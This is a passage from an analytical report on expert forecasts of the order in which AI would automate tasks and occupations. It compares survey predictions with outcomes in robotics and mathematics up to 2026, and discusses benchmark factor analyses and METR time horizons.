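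An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI therefore should not arrive before full automation of labour. If anything, the definition of full automation is slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that people could build the machines. In all three surveys, however, respondents put HLMI decades earlier. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

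| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | All occupations | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 259 and 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 461 and 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 1,714 and 774 |

The 2016 dates are 45 and 122 years after the survey, while the raw medians were 40 and 90 years. The figures differ because of how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points, then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

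The year when the combined forecast reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's own 50% year. Suppose three people's curves have reached 95%, 40% and 30% after 50 years. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before year 50, although two of the three people's own curves pass 50% after year 50.

The combined forecast also includes people who gave chances for fixed years, and their 50% dates are often extrapolations. The median respondent in this group gave full automation a 3% chance within 50 years. Extrapolating from that answer, the chance would reach 50% after about 1,140 years if the annual chance stayed constant, or after about 240 years if it grew in proportion to the time elapsed. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to such answers and combining the curves both require judgement.

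The fitted figures for AI researchers are much higher than the raw median of 50 years. In 2016 they were 80 years for people who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The figure for the Asian group is five years higher than its fitted figure for all occupations, which is impossible if "all occupations" includes AI researcher.

The gap between HLMI and full automation appears in the raw answers too, although curve fitting makes it look larger. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The forecasts also put HLMI before the automation of AI researchers. The raw medians for 2016 were 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researchers, and the fitted forecasts for 2023 had the same order. Taken literally, this means that machines would do every task better than people while people were still better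 at AI research.

### Why the two questions got different answers

Grace and colleagues write in the 2025 journal version of their paper that they do not know what causes the gap. Several explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

One explanation is that the questions about particular jobs pushed people's answers later. A respondent who says 50 years for AI researchers and is then asked for a job that will last even longer may feel obliged to give a bigger number. If so, the gap should shrink when people date all occupations without answering the other questions first. Answers should also rise from one question to the next, but the 2016 medians, in question order, were 10, 30, 13.5, 50, 100 and 90 years, with a lower number for retail salespeople than for surgeons. Respondents also gave a later date for AI researchers than for HLMI before they had to think of a late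 job, so that request cannot be the whole cause.

A weaker version of this explanation fits better. People who think about a real job remember parts of it that are hard to automate, while the phrase "every task" doesn't make them think of anything specific. In 2016 the HLMI question came at the start of the questionnaire, before any examples of tasks. If this explanation is right, asking people to list ten difficult tasks first would lead them to give later dates for HLMI.

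Another possible explanation, which Grace and colleagues suggested in the 2024 preprint, is that respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. If so, the jobs they expected to be automated after HLMI should be mainly physical. Surgery fits, but respondents expected AI research, which involves little physical work, to be automated even later.

Respondents may instead think of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as including deciding what to do and answering for the result. If so, people should expect machines to produce the typical products of a job long before they can do the job itself. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, given only a one-sentence research question. Respondents expected this before HLMI, and the automation of AI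 researchers after it. The comparison is imperfect because only the occupation question required the machine to be better and cheaper than people, but it is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations.

People may also have been thinking about adoption when they gave dates for occupations. The questionnaire told both groups to consider feasibility, and reminded the occupation group of this when it asked for a job that would be automated late, but respondents may not have read carefully. If they were thinking of adoption, they should have given late dates to jobs protected by law or custom, and early dates to jobs that employers are eager to automate. The dates for surgeons fit this pattern, but those for AI researchers don't, since AI companies want to automate their work and need no licence to do it. Ten years would also be a short time to replace the world's truck drivers, and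 is a more natural guess for when a truck could first drive itself.

The HLMI question was also the only one to include the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people asked when occupations would be automated could allow for a war or some other catastrophe. For this to lower a 10% chance to 0.01%, however, they would have had to see a 99.9% chance that a disruption would prevent full automation over the next 20 years, and hardly anyone can have believed that.

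Finally, many respondents may have had no settled view, so that small changes in wording moved their answers. In 2023, respondents asked for years put HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, though the two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Wording alone made a difference of 17 years, but the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was four times as large.

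The best explanation is probably that people took "task" to mean something narrower than a job, thought of more obstacles when they considered real jobs, and had no opinion firm enough to keep their answers consistent. A survey could test this by asking the same people both questions, with some of them asked about all occupations first.

Adamczewski instead combined the answers to the two questions, weighting them equally. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes the result, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the answers is reasonable if the two groups were making noisy guesses about the same event, but if they had different events in mind, the combined forecast doesn't apply to either one.

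How people read "task" matters most for last-job-to-fall arguments. Someone who reads it narrowly can believe that machines will do every well-defined piece of AI research decades before they can replace an AI researcher. Two people who both say "AI research will be automated last" may therefore disagree by decades about when that will happen.

### Interviews and forecasts since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the results were "coming soon", but no results have appeared on the AI Impacts blog since. The newer evidence comes from much smaller groups.

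Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Seventeen described a similar order, in which AI first gets very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

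That is very different from 2016, when the median researcher expected AI research to be automated 20 years after surgery. But the interviewers did not ask when AI would replace surgeons or salespeople, so the answers show the expected order only within technical work, not among all jobs. The group was also unusual, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited others through personal contacts.

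Participants at universities were more sceptical than those at AI companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, AI research would be a poor marker for outsiders, who might not find out until much later that machines could do it.

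A pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 tested the causal form more directly. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI had reached various milestones in research.

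The experts initially gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, but the experts barely moved, to 20.5%, even though such an event sounds dramatic. When the experts instead assumed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. As in the AI Impacts surveys, forecasts differed greatly depending on whether people imagined AI doing a piece of research or taking over the researcher's job.

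The two groups disagreed even more about the effects on the rest of the world. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the estimates did not converge. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean general AI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. With only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily change in a larger study. The participants' written reasons are more informative, because they show that people can agree that AI research may speed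 up and still disagree about whether the rest of the economy would too.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts, which has already made one large error about programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. Experts whose forecasts are several years too late for every ability can still be right about which will come last, but if their forecasts are too late only for programming and AI research, they will also have the order wrong.

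## How predicted orders compare with what happened

It is too early to grade most of the 2016 survey's forecasts about whole occupations, but the survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Machines have since reached many of these, so we can compare the predicted order with the actual one. A random group of respondents, usually 30 to 45 people, gave dates for each milestone. As with occupations, they estimated when machines would be able to do the task, not when people would adopt them.

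### Twelve milestones and their outcomes

The table gives median forecasts from Grace and colleagues, counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Years predicted | Date predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | Unmet in 2023, unclear since |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Unmet in 2023, unclear since |
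| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 | 6 | 2022 | Disputed |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021, disputed |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023, unclear since |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 |
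| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 | 2049 | Unmet in 2023, unclear since |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | 43.4 | 2059 | 2026, disputed |

The outcomes up to 2023 come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He graded all 32 milestones that year and called the task "hard and subjective". The later dates come from results in robotics and mathematics. The date for the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, is November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeekMath-V2. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90.

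Whether several milestones have been met depends on how strictly one reads their wording. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft players but did not reliably beat the best. The Python milestone described a system that receives a specification and a few examples of sorted lists, whereas language models learn from large amounts of code that already includes the standard sorting algorithms. A strict reader could therefore say that this milestone has not been met.

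Respondents expected machines to beat the best Angry Birds players before reaching any other milestone on the list, but Alexander found that none had done so by 2023. The most likely reason is that no leading laboratory tried very hard. If one could have succeeded within a year had it tried, the milestone was feasible and the forecast may have been right.

It is hard to say whether AI has reached the laundry, LEGO and bestseller milestones since 2023. Companies publish many videos of robots folding clothes, but the videos seldom show that a robot is as fast as a shop employee.

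### Counting pairs

A simple way to test a predicted order is to compare milestones in pairs and check whether the one with the earlier forecast came first. Guessing would get half the pairs right. Twelve milestones make 66 pairs. A pair is usable if machines have reached both milestones at known times, or have reached one and not the other. If they have reached neither, nobody knows yet which will come first.

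The most cautious count includes only pairs of milestones whose order is known. A milestone unmet in 2023 came after poker, Python, speech and essays, but it may have come before the Putnam result of 2025, so its pairing with Putnam is excluded. Of the 41 pairs that remain, the experts ordered 28 correctly, or 68%.

If the five milestones without a date are all still unmet in December 2026, another 15 pairs become usable. The experts ordered only one of those correctly, putting the robot race before the bestseller, so their share of correct pairs falls to 52%. The next table shows how each disputed case, on its own, changes this second count.

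| How the milestones are treated | Pairs right | Usable pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five still unmet | 29 | 56 | 52% |
| The same, but Python also unmet | 24 | 51 | 47% |
| The same, but mathematical research also unmet | 29 | 51 | 57% |
| The same, but without Angry Birds | 29 | 49 | 59% |
| The same, but StarCraft met in 2019 | 36 | 59 | 61% |

(The last row leaves out the pair of StarCraft and poker, which would share a year.)

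These shares are all fairly close to chance. The pairs also overlap, so one unusual milestone can cause many errors. Angry Birds alone accounts for seven of the 27 errors in the first row. Some forecasts were too close together for their order to mean much, such as 5.6 years for laundry and 6 for StarCraft. But even where the forecasts were more than ten years apart, the experts ordered only 14 of 24 pairs correctly.

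Separating physical from mental tasks shows where many of the errors came from. Laundry, LEGO and the race are physical, and the other nine milestones are mental. On the assumption that all five are still unmet:

- Among mental tasks, the experts got 19 of 33 pairs right (58%).
- Between a physical and a mental task, they got 10 of 21 right (48%). In nine of the 11 errors, the physical task came later than the mental one when they had expected it to come first.
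- Among physical tasks, they got neither of the two usable pairs right. They expected both laundry and LEGO to come before the race.

Moravec's paradox would have predicted the lag in laundry and LEGO, but it doesn't explain why running came first.

### Robots that can run

Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half-marathon alongside human runners in Beijing in April 2025, and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours. Operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

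A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor won the same event in 50 minutes 26 seconds while navigating by itself, faster than the men's world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. At the robot's average pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, compared with the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds set in 2021. The survey's 5 km milestone therefore seems to have been met, about two years earlier than the experts expected.

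By August 2026 robots were also faster than the fastest people over shorter distances. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports robot times of 8.86 seconds for 100 metres, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, and 38.15 seconds for 400 metres.

Running repeats one movement thousands of times, and engineers can improve it with stronger motors, longer legs and practice in simulation. A shirt takes a different shape each time somebody drops it in a basket, and the robot has to find the sleeves. A LEGO set requires a precise grip on hundreds of small parts. The experts may have focused on how impressive it would be to outrun a champion, when handling objects was the harder problem. Organisers have started to test that too. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), the games at which the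 robots ran these sprints included contests in logistics, hospitality and household services, but a robot does not have to match a shop employee to win a medal in one.

The half-marathon also shows how quickly the pair counts can change. Anyone grading the list in 2025 would have marked the race as unmet, because the best robots took more than twice as long as the best people. That grade changed within a year, and the grade for laundry could change as quickly.

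### An earlier check of all 32 milestones

Twelve milestones are a small, hand-picked sample. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that machines had reached ten, close to the nine or so that the forecasts implied.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

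Brier score = the average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance. If it happens, the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not, the penalty is only 0.01. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The experts' score rose from 0.19 in the first version of the post to 0.21 in a later one, after readers questioned two of the verdicts. Levermore changed StarCraft from met to unmet, and explaining a computer's moves in a game from unmet to met. The second change accounts for the whole increase, because the experts had given that milestone a low probability, which Levermore scored as 10%. The StarCraft change had no effect because the experts had given it a 50% probability, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

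To test whether the experts knew the order, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, so that poker, for example, might get the dates for laundry. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31. Levermore took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

The evidence is even weaker than it looks, because Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once. Levermore had rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which gave 24 milestones a 10% chance, seven a 50% chance and one a 90% chance. The average score across all possible shuffles is 0.27, so Levermore's shuffle scored worse than average. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. A forecaster who knew that ten milestones would be met, but not which ones, could have matched the experts' score of 0.21 by giving every milestone a 31% chance.

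This is partly because the rounding treats a median of six years and a median of 50 years as the same 10%, which discards most of what the experts said about order. Comparing milestones in pairs keeps that information. Pairing each of the ten milestones met by February 2023 with each of the 22 unmet ones gives 220 pairs, and in every pair the met milestone came first. Based on the medians that Levermore lists, the experts ordered 105 pairs correctly and 57 incorrectly, and gave both milestones the same date in the other 58. Excluding ties, they got 65% right. The smoothed medians in the paper by Grace and colleagues have hardly any ties, and the same comparison using nine of the ten met milestones gives 67%.

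That is better than guessing, but shuffled forecasts would also vary by about 11 percentage points either side of 50%, so luck could explain much of it. The success also comes mostly from four milestones that the experts put at least 20 years away: translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam and proving top theorems. None had happened by February 2023. Without those four, the experts got 65 pairs right and 57 wrong, or 53%. They could tell that some tasks were further off, but they did little better than chance at ordering the nearer ones. Almost half of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, which suggests that many respondents picked a round number.

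The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order its respondents expected and the order in which machines reached the milestones. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The respondents also gave future dates for several milestones that machines had already reached. They expected machines to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, so some of them were evidently not following the areas they were asked about.

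By 2023, the best evidence for the experts' order was that machines had not yet done the four tasks the experts thought most distant, but machines did two of them within the next three years.

### Mathematics, the milestone placed last

Respondents in 2016 gave mathematical research a later date than any other milestone. By Alexander's figures, the median date for research mathematics moved from 2066 in that first survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey, and the date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the median member of a panel of 339 experts gave AI a 60% chance of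 solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

Meanwhile, models were progressing through mathematics in roughly the order that people do. In mid-2024 school mathematics still challenged them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The Putnam result followed in November. Todd reports that the best score on an earlier FrontierMath test, made up of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

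Models next began to solve open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Some observers doubted that this changed much. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still argued that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it accepted that they could produce stunning results at the level of a PhD researcher.

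That judgement aged quickly. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 6 October it released 372 results on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the details:

- The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.
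- For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
- At least three of the results were of the importance that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.
- Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing that a subscriber to ChatGPT Pro might use, at a rough cost of $100 to $1,000.

Mathematicians saw more than brute force in the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes how the "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems both used one of Sauer's favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric object with one from another field. Tim Santens had thought another result was "complete science fiction".

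On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) then ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

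Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results both in OpenAI's release and among djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade. These figures are no evidence that AI was disproportionately solving problems that need only a counterexample, which a machine can find by trying many cases.

Whether all this meets the 2016 milestone depends on its wording. The milestone was a machine that could "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of a top journal, "including generating the theorems to prove".

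The model produced hundreds of results at once, at modest cost, which seems to meet the "routinely" condition. It failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but any mathematician would have too.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker example of autonomous work because Alpöge worked on it with the models.

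Whether AI can generate theorems worth proving is disputed. A model can easily state new conjectures and prove some of them, but nobody has similarly shown that it can choose ones mathematicians would want to read about. The October results could not test this because people had already posed the problems.

The milestone also required only that a leading laboratory could achieve the task within a year, so a lenient judge could consider it fully met. A strict judge would say that AI has automated proving theorems but not yet choosing which ones to prove. Either way, AI achieved the larger part of the task about 33 years earlier than forecast.

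The experts were right that research mathematics would come after the Putnam, and they would probably have put the olympiad before both. But they placed mathematics as a whole too late relative to other work, perhaps because they assumed that something few people can do would also be among the hardest things for machines. A proof is text, a computer can check it, and a model can practise on millions of problems without doing any physical work. These advantages also make some AI research easy to automate.

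The result is awkward for anyone who had used mathematics as a marker. In the same autumn, the agents in Owen and Bye's test fell far short of matching a training technique that people had invented. So machines could settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century while still doing poorly at inventing improvements to themselves. The theorems also didn't transform other work at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected the ideas behind them to lead to some eventually.

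### Rankings of occupations

Economists have also ranked whole occupations, usually without dates. The best-known ranking is by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In 2013, according to Epoch AI's review of the field, they asked AI researchers whether each of 70 occupations could soon be fully automated. They then modeled how the answers related to nine skills that the O\*NET database records for every occupation, and used the model to score the rest. About half of American employment came out at high risk, meaning a score above 70%.

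The nine skills stood for three supposed bottlenecks, kinds of work that AI would find hard:

1. perception and manipulation, such as using one's hands in a cramped space;
2. creative intelligence, such as having original ideas;
3. social intelligence, such as persuading or caring for people.

The first bottleneck has held up best, judging by laundry and LEGO. The second looks much weaker after 2026, at least where a computer can check whether an original idea works. The third is harder to judge, because models can pass for human in a short conversation, but a social worker's job requires much more than that.

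The ranking placed hand sewers among the occupations at highest risk, alongside telemarketers and insurance underwriters. This is odd even though the ranking took the first bottleneck into account, because sewing by hand requires controlling soft fabric, which is what makes laundry difficult. The ranking looks better on "mathematical technicians", who apply standard formulas to other people's problems and were also near the top.

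Checks of such rankings against real workplaces have given mixed results. O\*NET asks workers and experts how automated each job is, and its ratings showed more automation over time in occupations that Frey and Osborne scored highly. But the scores added no predictive power once researchers accounted for basic features of the job, such as whether a machine sets the pace of work. The scores may therefore have reflected factory equipment rather than AI.

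The unit of analysis also made a large difference. When Melanie Arntz and colleagues used the same scores to estimate the risk for workers' individual tasks, the share of jobs at high risk across developed countries fell to 9%. Most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate, even when the job as a whole looks routine.

Later researchers built measures specifically for AI. Some linked progress on AI tests to the abilities that jobs require, some had people rate how suitable tasks were for machine learning, and one compared job descriptions with the text of patents. If the order in which AI would take over occupations were obvious, these measures should roughly agree.

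Measures of how easily AI could automate different occupations hardly agree with each other. Epoch AI compared them across the occupations in O\*NET and found that, for the two most similar AI measures, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. Other pairs showed no relationship. If the scores follow a bell curve, two rankings with that correlation will put two randomly chosen occupations in the same order about 59% of the time.

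The examples at the top of each list show how different they are:

| Basis of the measure | Occupations rated among the most exposed |
|---|---|
| Progress on AI tests | Genetic counsellors, actuaries, financial examiners |
| Suitability for machine learning | Concierges, morticians, brokerage clerks |
| Overlap with AI patents | Chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators |
| Tasks a language model could halve in time | Mathematicians, accountants, journalists |

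Part of the disagreement is about definitions. AI can help with many of the tasks in a job without being able to take the job over, and it is unclear which of these several of the measures are meant to capture. They could each be right about something different, but anyone who wants to know which job will be last has to choose one, and there was little evidence on which to choose. The review covers work up to 2023, so newer measures may do better. The 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in the last row of the table, already did well to list mathematicians, though the researchers had the advantage of seeing GPT-4 first.

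### Errors about speed and errors about order

Forecasts made much closer to the event have also been wrong. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who took what the leaders predicted within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

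Todd's forecasts were too slow as well, though more optimistic than most. In 2025 Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Todd also expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

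These are mainly errors about speed. They make the predicted order wrong only when they differ from task to task. Todd's comparison shows some of this variation. Forecasters predicted much slower progress in mathematics and programming than occurred, but most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026.

The 2016 milestones show the same unevenness over a longer period. The main part of mathematical research took about a quarter of the time the experts predicted, and the Putnam took a little more than a quarter. School essays took about 70% of the predicted time and the robot race about 80%. By early 2023, laundry had already taken longer than predicted. Shortening all the experts' timelines by the same proportion would still have left mathematics in last place.

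## Whether AI ability rises along a single scale of difficulty

Machines reached the 2016 milestones at such uneven speeds that AI ability may not have a single scale. The ladder form of the argument needs at least a loose one, on which a machine that can do hard tasks can probably do easier ones. Researchers can now check how closely different abilities rise together, using the scores of hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models.

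### Reducing many scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. The average model had taken only about seven of the tests. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but the researchers could link them through other models that shared tests with both. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

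score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searched for the values that best reproduced the 1,324 known scores.

To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, the set of pronoun problems, a difficulty of 0 and an *α* of 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4 gets 83% of the WinoGrande problems right and GPT-5 93%.

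The formula, which uses one number per model, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Principal component analysis, another way to look for a common factor, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so a model that is better than others on one test tends to be better on all of them. This result does not conflict with the 81% from the other analysis, which used different tests and calculations.

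Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises such correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged two to twelve, because both increase with age, but only weakly among ten-year-olds. The common factor may therefore be much weaker among models available in the same month.

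Some of the variation that the common factor doesn't explain is systematic. Models scored high on the second component in the principal component analysis if they were good at operating software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude", since the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's. The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on programming.

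A similar split appeared among the leading models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, built on the method of Ho and colleagues, uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. If ability rose along a single scale, the model with the higher overall score would lead in both subjects.

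These differences are small compared with the progress both models made on everything, so this test is consistent with the looser version of the ladder form. Whether to accept that version depends on why abilities rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

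The difference between the two worlds matters a great deal to a last-job-to-fall argument. In the deep world, a model that masters a very hard task has probably acquired what it needs for easier ones. A model in the contingent world has acquired only what somebody trained it to do, so AI could master a hard task that many developers are paying for before an easy one that no developer cares about. Epoch AI regards the "Claudiness" component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and the money developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that none of them had trained on and see whether the general factor predicts their scores. Such a task is hard to find because nobody outside the companies knows what the models have trained on.

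### Why a common factor does not give the human order

Even if one factor explained every score perfectly, models might not master tasks in order of their difficulty for people. The invented scores below show why.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally | 60% | 80% | 95% | 1% |
| Count the apples in a cluttered photograph | 10% | 30% | 60% | 99% |

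Model C beats B and B beats A on both tests, so a single number ranks the models without error. But all three models score lower on counting apples than on multiplication, while people find multiplication harder. Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each benchmark entirely from the scores of AI models, so their results cannot confirm that the order of difficulty is the same for AI models and people.

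Under the formula, which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model. Take one benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 1, and another with a difficulty of 2.2 and an *α* of 5. A model with a capability of 1 scores 27% on the first and 0.2% on the second. A model with a capability of 3 scores 73% and 98%, so the second benchmark is harder for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. This can also happen with real tests, for example when one has problems of very mixed difficulty and the other has problems that are all alike.

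The scale is also least reliable at the top, where a forecaster would look for a last task. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so there is little information about how hard these are, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. The August 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and points out that the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions, so a rise from 150 to 160 points need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

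For a specialised machine, the index and the marker can be entirely unrelated. According to Epoch AI, a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Deep Blue would be an extreme case.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR avoids some of these problems by using a unit taken from human work. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

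1. METR pays people skilled in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

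By spring 2026, the tests had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). On these, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

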